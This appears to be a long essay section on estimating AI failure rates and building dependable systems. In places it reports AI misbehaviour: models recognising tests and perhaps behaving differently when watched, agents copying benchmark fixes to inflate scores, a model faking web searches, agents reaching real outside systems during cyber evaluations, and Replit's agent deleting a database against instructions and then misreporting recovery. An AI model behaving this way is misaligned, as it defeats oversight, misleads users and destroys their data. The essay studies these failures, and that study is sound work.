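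A tester who draws requests at random uses most trials on requests the system handles well. If failures cluster, the tester can learn much more from each trial by looking for the clusters.

Kim, Gu and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They took nine templates, such as a problem about a juggler with coloured golf balls, and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They gave these to three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low-effort setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran each model several times on each problem and used its most common answer as the final one.

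The failures clustered heavily around particular numbers. On the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sweetened coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the recipe had one cup of water, because the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons. Gemini often went wrong when an area was 35, and couldn't reliably multiply 35 by 43.

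Kim and colleagues used this pattern to estimate the failure rate with fewer runs:

1. They drew versions of the problem at random and recorded which ones the model got wrong.
2. They made the names and numbers in those failures more likely to come up in the next round.
3. They repeated this for ten rounds, so that more and more of the tests fell where the model was weak.
4. They mixed in some purely random draws, between 10% and 50%, so as not to neglect the rest of the problem.
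5. They gave each failure a weight to correct for having searched for it.

The weight w of a failure is the chance of drawing its input under ordinary random sampling, divided by the chance of drawing it under the steered sampling. If N trials produce k failures, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_k}{N}$$

Suppose a refund agent fails only on tickets bought with vouchers. These make up 1% of requests, and the agent gets 10% of them wrong, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. A random test of 1,000 requests would find about one failure. If half of the 1,000 requests involved vouchers, the test would find about 50. Vouchers would then make up 50% of the test but only 1% of real requests, so each failure is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. A random test would need about 53,000 requests to be as precise.

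Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision in their best case, which was Gemini on one template. The largest reduction for any other combination of model and template was 17-fold, most were less than tenfold, and a few combinations showed almost none. The Gemini result also depended on taking the most common of 16 answers. When they took the most common of four, the reduction on the same template nearly disappeared because one-off errors obscured the pattern.

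The "five nines" in the title means 99.999% accuracy, but the failure rates in the experiments were mostly well above one in 100,000. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. The search has to find a failure before it can identify which inputs are more likely to fail. If failures occurred once in ten million inputs, the first round would probably find none, and the method would be no better than random sampling.

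Even so, the experiment weakens the sceptic's premise. Two models that both scored above 99.9% on one template had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that a normal benchmark would miss. Knowing where failures cluster also helps firms fix them. If 82% of failures involve one value, a firm can remove that 82% by sending those cases to a person.

### Why open-ended requests are harder

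The mathematics problems had a fixed list of blanks, a known set of values for each and a correct answer that a program could calculate. Nobody can list every message a patient might send to a hospital, so a tester can't simply make the dangerous ones more likely and calculate the right weights. A program also can't calculate the correct answer to a patient's message, so a doctor may have to decide whether each of the system's answers is a failure.

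The weights greatly affect the estimate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats but only 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs finds an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs finds 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by that ratio gives 90.7% in either test. The hospital has no such ratio for the many ways in which a patient might describe chest pain. If it thinks a dangerous kind of message makes up 1% of its traffic when the real share is 3%, its estimate of the resulting failures will be a third of the true number.

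A tester can group messages by features such as language, symptom and age, then test more messages from the groups with the most failures. This finds problems that affect a whole group, such as bad advice to people who write in Polish. It works less well if failures depend on an unusual combination of details that occurs across different groups.

Skilled attackers can also search for rare failures. Kaur imagines a team that could break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. If the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts, an ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. Kaur made up these percentages for illustration. To measure the real ones, a developer would have to try the team on models it already knew to be unsafe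 or acceptable. An attack campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it involves, because each prompt builds on the last. It can show that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary users will run into it.

The third premise is therefore true of a general medical assistant if one serious error in a million answers is too many, but it is false for small refunds, where 78 trials without a failure may be enough. Between these extremes, an agent with a short list of possible requests and actions is much easier to test than a chatbot that answers anything, and steered sampling widens the difference.

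### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply to the version tested, so strictly, a firm's 3,000 clean trials of an old version don't count as trials of a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be much worse than the old one. The only way they see to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining a language model can change its answer to any request, so a firm usually can't limit its retesting to one function.

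The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users replaced a version with a very long record of use. That record was good evidence about the old version, but OpenAI couldn't have used it to foresee the problem with the new one.

Firms don't always have to repeat all their tests after a change. If an airline changes how its booking page displays prices and can show that the agent never reads that page, its earlier test results still hold. They may not hold if the airline changes the model, because all of the agent's behaviour depends on it.

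The airline can also replay past requests through both versions in a safe copy of its system and compare what they do. The new agent can fail where the old one succeeded only if it acts differently, so

$$f_{\text{new}} \le f_{\text{old}} + P(\text{the two versions act differently})$$

Suppose the old agent has handled three million requests without a failure, and the new one takes the same actions on a random sample of 300,000. The rule of three bounds the old agent's failure rate at one in a million and the rate at which the new agent acts differently at one in 100,000. Together, these bounds put the new agent's failure rate below 1.1 in 100,000, with at least 90% confidence. A program can compare the refunds, so nobody has to mark 300,000 answers. This works for actions such as payments, but two versions of a chatbot will rarely use the same words, so somebody has to judge whether the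 difference matters.

A supplier's good record with earlier models is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an assessor starts with no view about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten good releases in a row, the estimated probability that the next will also be good is 11/12, so there is about an 8% chance that it will fall short. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products, and a new language model may have different training data, tools and abilities.

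Some systems change between releases. An agent that saves lessons from its work and uses them later may behave differently within a day. Pan and colleagues would treat each change the agent keeps as a new version that the firm has to test again and monitor. An airline that can't test and monitor each version could turn off the agent's memory or limit it to facts such as a customer's seat preference.

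Frequent updates limit how much evidence a firm can collect. A firm with 50,000 requests a day needs 60 days to reach three million uses of one version. If its supplier replaces the model every 30 days, the firm only reaches 1.5 million. Use alone then can't show that the failure rate is below two in a million, even if the firm checks every request and finds no failures. The firm could keep the old version longer, but it would miss the supplier's latest safety fixes.

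## Whether test results carry over to actual use

An airline could test its refund agent on 300,000 cases and still get the failure rate wrong, because the answer key has mistakes or because customers ask for things the test left out. A bigger test wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A test is valid if it measures what the tester says it measures, on inputs like those the system will get in use. The sceptic's fourth premise is that tests of AI systems often aren't valid, so good results may not carry over to actual use.

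### Wrong answer keys

Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contain errors such as a wrong answer or an ambiguous instruction. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more accurate and noticeably better calibrated on the 26 tasks without errors than on the full set.

Suppose an agent solves every task and states 95% confidence each time. If a fifth of the answer key is wrong, the agent scores 80% and looks overconfident by 15 points, when it was actually underconfident by 5. Its outcome consistency stays the same, because the same correct answers are marked wrong on every run. That may be why Rabanser and colleagues found no reliable improvement in consistency on the sound tasks.

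Benchmarks for programming have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source projects, in which a model has to fix a reported bug and pass tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each candidate problem and removed the ones that looked unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different name would fail.

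Those 82 flawed problems are 16% of the whole set. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, the top model passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, which means that faults in a benchmark can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

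### Test problems in the training data

A model can also pass a test because its developers trained it on the answers. SWE-bench problems come from public code that many companies use for training. OpenAI looked for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix for some problems or their exact wording, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included which software release had introduced it.

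Agents can also look up the answers to test problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. According to a blog post by Hyrax (2026), researchers at the coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix for 63% of the problems it solved. When they blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, retrieving fixes inflated the score, but the model could have solved about three-quarters of the retrieved problems without looking them up, though perhaps partly from memory.

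This is less of a problem for a hospital than for a public ranking, because the hospital can write test questions from its own unpublished records, keep them away from the supplier and block the system's access to the answers.

### AI graders

Few firms can pay people to grade hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers often use another AI model as the grader. When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

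Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of requests. The grader catches 90% of the failures but also flags 1% of the good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags

$$\underbrace{100 \times 0.90}_{\text{real failures}} + \underbrace{99{,}900 \times 0.01}_{\text{false alarms}} = 90 + 999 = 1{,}089$$

The reported failure rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only one flag in twelve is a real failure.

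A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If r is the reported rate, a the false-alarm rate and c the share of failures that the grader catches, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{r - a}{c - a}$$

which gives 0.1% here. But suppose the grader's false-alarm rate is really 1.1% and the tester thinks it is 1%. The corrected estimate is then 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. It is usually better to have people check the 1,089 flagged answers. That removes the false alarms, but the ten failures that the grader missed are still somewhere among the other 98,911 answers.

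Graders can have far fewer false alarms than this. A grader that flags only two answers in 100,000 has at most two false alarms, but it could still have missed many failures.

In the SWE-bench Pro audit, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken problems, while human engineers found 249. The OpenAI team says the two groups differed most on lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Rabanser and colleagues list using an AI grader as a limitation of their safety scores. A grading error of a few percentage points would barely change Claude 3 Haiku's 64% violation rate, but it could account for much of GPT-5.5's 6%.

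### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

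*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found an even clearer difference. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the tests were identifiable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

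Both teams asked the model directly, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking about a conversation doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering. Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a test gives a lower limit, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In tests of whether it would scheme against its developers, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

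At worst, a model would never fail when it recognised a test. If it recognised a share a of tests, and its failure rate otherwise was the same as in use, the two rates would be related by

$$f_{\text{test}} = (1-a)\,f_{\text{use}}$$

A test of 3,000 cases without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.1%. If the model recognised 27% of the cases as tests, only about 2,200 would count as evidence of how it behaves in actual use, and the bound would rise to 0.14%. If it recognised 99%, only 30 would count, and the bound would be about 10%. If it recognised every case, it could pass a test of any size, whatever its failure rate in actual use.

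It is unclear how much awareness of being tested changes the behavior of real models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to give an alignment assessment because the model it was evaluating mentioned being tested so often.

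Other evidence suggests that models often behave much the same when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites research in which mentioning a test had a limited effect on behaviour. These findings are much more reassuring for a firm that tolerates a 5% failure rate than for one that tolerates 0.1%, because a gap of one percentage point would be ten times the stricter firm's limit.

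Recognising a test probably affects how often a model breaks rules more than how often it makes honest mistakes. A model that can't multiply 35 by 43 will usually get it wrong whether or not it recognises a test, but an agent that skips identity checks in ordinary use might perform them all in a test. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

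### Users who ask differently from test writers

Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference isn't a flaw, because the test prompts were written to imitate attackers and the real queries came from ordinary users. But it means that a system's good results on the test prompts are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

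As Kaur points out, a clean test sets no limit on the failure rate in use unless the tester assumes something about how the two kinds of input are related. One workable assumption is that each type of request fails equally often in the test and in use. If no type is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then

$$f_{\text{use}} \le w\, f_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose messages in Polish make up 1% of a hospital's test but 20% of its real traffic, and no other type of message is as under-represented. Polish messages are then 20 times as common in use as in the test, so a test that bounds the failure rate at 0.1% bounds it at only 2% in use. If the test has no Polish messages, it gives no bound on the failure rate in use.

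Even when a test has the right mix of subjects, its results can still fail to carry over to actual use if users word their requests differently. GPT-5.2 lost 13% of its accuracy on the airline tasks when Rabanser and colleagues paraphrased them.

### Replaying past cases

A firm can test a new model on realistic inputs by replaying old conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. AI graders counted how often the answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The team used these counts to forecast the model's behaviour after release, then checked the forecasts by running the same graders on its real conversations. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

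When a rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a test of deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecasts of the rates themselves were within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Many of its rates had barely changed from the previous model's, so that assumption was often close to correct.

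The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Even a firm that had allowed for ten times the forecast would have underestimated the rate. They mostly attribute the error to differences between their replay setup and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

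Replay largely removes the problems of unusual inputs and obvious test cues. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But it doesn't remove grading errors. The forecasts and the later checks used the same graders, so if the graders always missed a certain kind of lie, the forecasts would still look accurate.

The main difficulty is getting access to suitable records. Williams and colleagues also tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data, so people without private data can still make rough forecasts.

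Agents are harder to replay because an untested agent could send real emails or change live databases. For coding agents, researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool calls. A model asked to tell the simulated runs from the real ones did no better than chance.

Like any test of limited size, replay can miss very rare failures. It also misses failures that arise from new features or from how users react to the new model's answers.

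### Trying the system on live requests

A firm can run a new system alongside its staff without letting it affect anyone. The airline's clerks handle each refund as usual, while the agent receives the same request and records what it would have done. Testing on current requests avoids the risk that old records no longer match them, and the clerks' decisions provide a comparison. The airline pays for both the clerks and the agent, and someone has to decide which was right when they disagree. The method misses failures that depend on the agent's own actions, because the airline never learns how a customer would have answered a question that only the agent would have asked.

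In a staged release, the agent's actions take effect, but only for a small group at first, so the firm can see how customers respond and how the agent works with live tools. OpenAI gave a model built for long tasks a limited internal release, paused it after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in use.

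In a staged release, the first users are the ones harmed if something goes wrong, and rare failures take longer to appear because the group is small. If an airline with 50,000 requests a day sends 1% of them to an AI agent, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests will come up about every 20 days. A staged release also misses harms that the firm doesn't measure. For example, users in OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it.

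In a randomised field trial, the airline assigns each request by chance to the agent or to a clerk, then compares outcomes such as money wrongly paid and complaints upheld. Without random assignment, the agent might look better only because it received easier requests. The airline also relies less on a grader's opinion of each answer because it measures outcomes.

These trials are slow and expensive, and some customers get the worse service. The airline would need thousands of requests in each group to detect that the agent had halved a 1% failure rate. The trial would probably miss a much rarer disaster, and its result might not apply once the supplier changed the model.

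Monitoring after release covers the requests people actually make, including ones nobody foresaw. Its biggest drawback is that the firm finds harm only after it has happened. Monitoring that relies on complaints also misses failures nobody reports. An airline customer who receives too small a refund will complain, but one who receives too much may keep quiet, so the airline should check a random sample of refunds as well as complaints.

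A change in the number of failures can also be misleading. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. An airline that compared the week before an update with the week after could easily credit or blame the update for a change it didn't cause.

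### Matching the method to the claim

The fourth premise holds when firms use public benchmark scores to predict failures in their own work. It is weaker when a firm tests the system on its own past cases, releases it in stages and checks its forecasts against what happens. Such a firm can estimate common failures well enough for uses with a wide margin of safety. To estimate rare and serious failures, it needs realistic inputs, enough cases for those failures to appear, and a grader that recognises them.

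| Method | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Model X solves more problems of this kind than model Y, if the answer key is sound and the models haven't seen it | Model X will rarely fail our customers |
| Private test from a firm's own records | The failure rate is below a stated limit for the types of request tested | The limit also holds for types left out |
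| Attack by skilled testers | This weakness exists | Ordinary users will meet it once in 10,000 requests |
| Replay of past cases | This kind of failure will probably become more or less common, and its rate will be roughly this | The new model has no very rare failures |
| Running in parallel | The agent would have made the same decision as staff in this share of current cases | Customers will respond well to the agent |
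| Staged release | The system worked for this group, with live tools, during this period | It is safe for groups that haven't used it |
| Randomised field trial | The system caused better or worse outcomes than the existing service | The next version will do the same |
| Monitoring after release | We found this many failures in this many uses | There were no failures that we missed |

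## Building a dependable system around a fallible model

Engineers often build dependable systems from undependable parts. An airliner, for example, has a second engine in case one fails. The first half of the sceptic's fifth premise is that technical safeguards can't make a system built around a fallible AI model dependable. These safeguards matter most in automation, where nobody reviews an output before it takes effect.

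### Asking several times and taking a vote

Suppose a model decides whether customers qualify for a refund and is wrong 5% of the time. The airline asks three such models and follows the majority, which is wrong when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

For three times the computing cost, the airline makes about a seventh as many mistakes.

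But perhaps 2% of requests involve a badly worded fare rule that misleads every model. Each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but only its errors on other requests are independent. The shared errors are common-cause failures, which defeat several safeguards at once because the safeguards share a weakness.

| Number of models voting | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 2% of requests mislead every model |
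|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.03% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.00% |

The cheapest way to use voting is to ask one model several times and take its most common answer. This helps agent B, which fails each task 10% of the time at random, because the majority of three tries would be right 97% of the time. It doesn't help agent A, which would get its tenth task wrong on every try. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of tries grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of cases where the model's most common answer is right. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics tests, voting did not remove the failures that clustered around particular numbers.

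Using different models should help more, but they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

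Some of this agreement occurs because one wrong option is more plausible than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that in a study of 38 models and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. They also measured how differently each pair of models writes by compressing their answers together, since texts with common patterns compress into a smaller file. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. A firm could reduce shared errors by choosing models that write differently, but it couldn't eliminate them.

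Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a vote. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation ρ between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

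The majority answer of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected with independent errors. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes in a test where they chose the better of two answers. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth 1.6 independent votes.

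A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model in the group. On a second set of 1,000 sentence pairs, a majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 84.2%.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the error rate that would remain with an unlimited number of models:

$$e_{\infty} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

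Here e is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r measures how strongly a hidden common factor, such as the difficulty of the case, drives all the models' errors. r is not Kohli's ρ. If e is 5%, the remaining error rate is 0.5% when r is 0.4 and 3.3% when r is 0.8. The tenfold improvement at r = 0.4 may be enough for refunds, but an agent that sets drug doses would still make far too many errors.

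### Splitting a task into small steps

Voting works best on small questions that a model usually gets right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied it to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that had to produce the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

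Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate job for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. They gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move and the position after it.
2. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which suggested that the model was confused.
3. They kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
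4. They passed the winning position on to a new call.

If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The chance of completing s steps without an error is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power s. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of solving the whole puzzle without voting. The chance rises to 35% with a two-vote lead and 99.9% with a three-vote lead. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

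The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were all alike, and each had one right answer, so a program could count identical votes. The model also rarely failed twice on the same step; in two runs over the same 10,000 steps, it got none wrong both times. Ordinary code could have solved the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could carry out a very long task.

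Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model chooses between two answers and is right 40% of the time, the right answer is the first to gain a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. Voting also doesn't fix a bad plan. If an insurer's list of steps omits checking whether a policy has lapsed, a system could carry out every step correctly and still pay an invalid claim. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models divide up the task themselves, but so far they have only preliminary results on multiplying large numbers.

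A firm that knows the steps in a task can often assign some of them to ordinary software. An airline could use a language model to identify which booking a customer means and a conventional program to calculate the refund. The model could still pick the wrong booking, but it could not miscalculate the refund.

### Automatic checkers

A checker can compare an answer with something outside the model, such as a booking record or a set of formal rules. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SysMLv2, a language in which engineers describe systems such as vehicles and medical devices. Four AI models each translated 151 plain-English descriptions. An industrial program checked the 604 results for errors such as references to nonexistent parts. If it found any, the model received the error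 report and tried again.

Of the 604 translations, 309 conformed to the program's rules at first, 510 after one repair, and 570 after two. All of them conformed after at most seven repairs, which puts the failure rate for similar descriptions below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. When an error persisted, it was usually because the model had left the flagged lines unchanged.

LaVoie and colleagues evaluated only the translations' conformity, not whether they meant the right thing. For example, one description calls for a blood glucose meter that warns its user when the battery is empty. A translation that attached the warning to the wrong event could still pass every check. The conformity results also depended on the checker, since a simpler one that looked only at grammar accepted 60 first attempts that the industrial program rejected.

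Repeated checking removes only the errors that the checker can detect. If 90% of a model's answers are right, 8% have detectable errors and 2% have undetectable ones, and each retry is a fresh attempt, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{2}{90+2} \approx 2.2\%$$

This is much better than the original 10%, but further retries can't improve it.

A simple check can miss many of the errors in a model's legal citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access and found that only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rule or didn't exist. A program with a database of statutes could reject all the invented rules, but it would accept a real statute that had nothing to do with the case.

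If no program can check the answers, a firm may use a second AI model. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A second model is probably more useful if it has information that the first lacked. If both read the same outdated fare table, they can easily agree on the wrong refund.

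### Declining doubtful cases

A system can also abstain, passing the cases it is least sure about to a person. Conformal methods are a family of statistical techniques that can provide a guarantee for such a rule, even if the model's stated confidence is badly calibrated. The firm takes n past cases with known answers and records the system's answer and confidence for each. It then chooses the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies

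$$\frac{w+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here w is the number of past cases above the threshold that the system got wrong, and α is the rate of wrong answers the firm will accept. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the system getting the next case wrong. If future cases resemble past ones, the chance that the system answers a new case and gets it wrong is at most α. With 999 past cases and an α of 1%, at most nine wrong answers can fall above the threshold.

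The number of cases that the system can answer depends on how well its confidence identifies mistakes. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time, and its wrong answers must not exceed 1% of all cases. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, it could answer every case it would get right. If its confidence contained no information, it could answer only about one case in ten, because a tenth of those answers would be wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues tested airline agents, most of the models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures. Under the same 1% limit, an agent with GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% and uninformative confidence could answer only about 5% of requests.

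The limit applies to all requests, including those the system hands over. If the system answers only a fifth of requests, a 1% limit allows up to 5% of its answers to be wrong. Conformal methods also need many test cases to limit rare failures. With an α of one in 100,000, the firm needs at least 99,999 past cases, with no wrong answers above the threshold. With fewer cases, the formula would make the system abstain every time.

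The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that past and future cases are as alike as cards from one shuffled deck. This assumption could fail for a hospital's messages when a new virus arrives, or when patients learn which answers get them a prescription. The firm can monitor for such changes and set a new threshold, but by then the system may already have given wrong answers.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is for the average case. The rate could be 1% overall but 4% for people who write in Polish. A hospital can set a separate threshold for each group if it identifies the groups in advance and has enough past cases from each.

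### Limiting the damage

Limits on what an agent can do reduce the severity of its failures but not their frequency. Suppose an airline lets its agent pay at most $200 per refund and $50,000 in total per day. If the agent starts approving every claim, the airline loses no more than $50,000 that day. The airline can rely on this limit without knowing how often the agent fails or whether its failures have a common cause.

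A limit also changes how reliable the agent has to be. If a successful request is worth $2 and a failure could cost $2 million, the agent breaks even at about one failure in a million requests. If a cap reduces the possible loss to $200, the break-even rate becomes

$$f^{*} = \frac{2}{2+200} \approx 1\%$$

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, instead of three million. This is probably the best technical answer to the sceptic, because an ordinary test can then confirm the required failure rate.

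Making actions reversible helps in a similar way. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a bank can hold large payments overnight. These precautions only work if someone notices the mistake in time, and some actions, such as emailing a patient's medical records to a stranger, can't be undone at all.

Limits also block useful actions. When a storm cancels hundreds of flights, the daily cap could stop legitimate refunds until an employee raises it. An agent restricted enough that none of its actions can do harm may not be useful enough to deploy.

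Limits on what an agent can do have to be enforced outside the model. Pan and colleagues recommend writing rules for an agent as carefully as for a junior operator, then enforcing them through permissions and separate software that the agent can't override. They would restrict its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". These barriers also need testing, because AI laboratories' agents reached real outside systems during cyber evaluations in 2026.

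### Air Canada and Replit

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

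Moffatt used the chatbot shortly before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been trained on human feedback. But a language model could easily make the same mistake. A spending cap wouldn't have helped, because the harm came from the chatbot's advice. A checker that compared the answer with the policy page might have caught the error. Air Canada could also have had the chatbot display the relevant policy instead of paraphrasing it, though customers would then have had to read the policy themselves.

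In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it in a prompt not to make any changes. Permission limits would have been much more useful than that instruction, which left the agent with the access it needed to delete the data. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he did.

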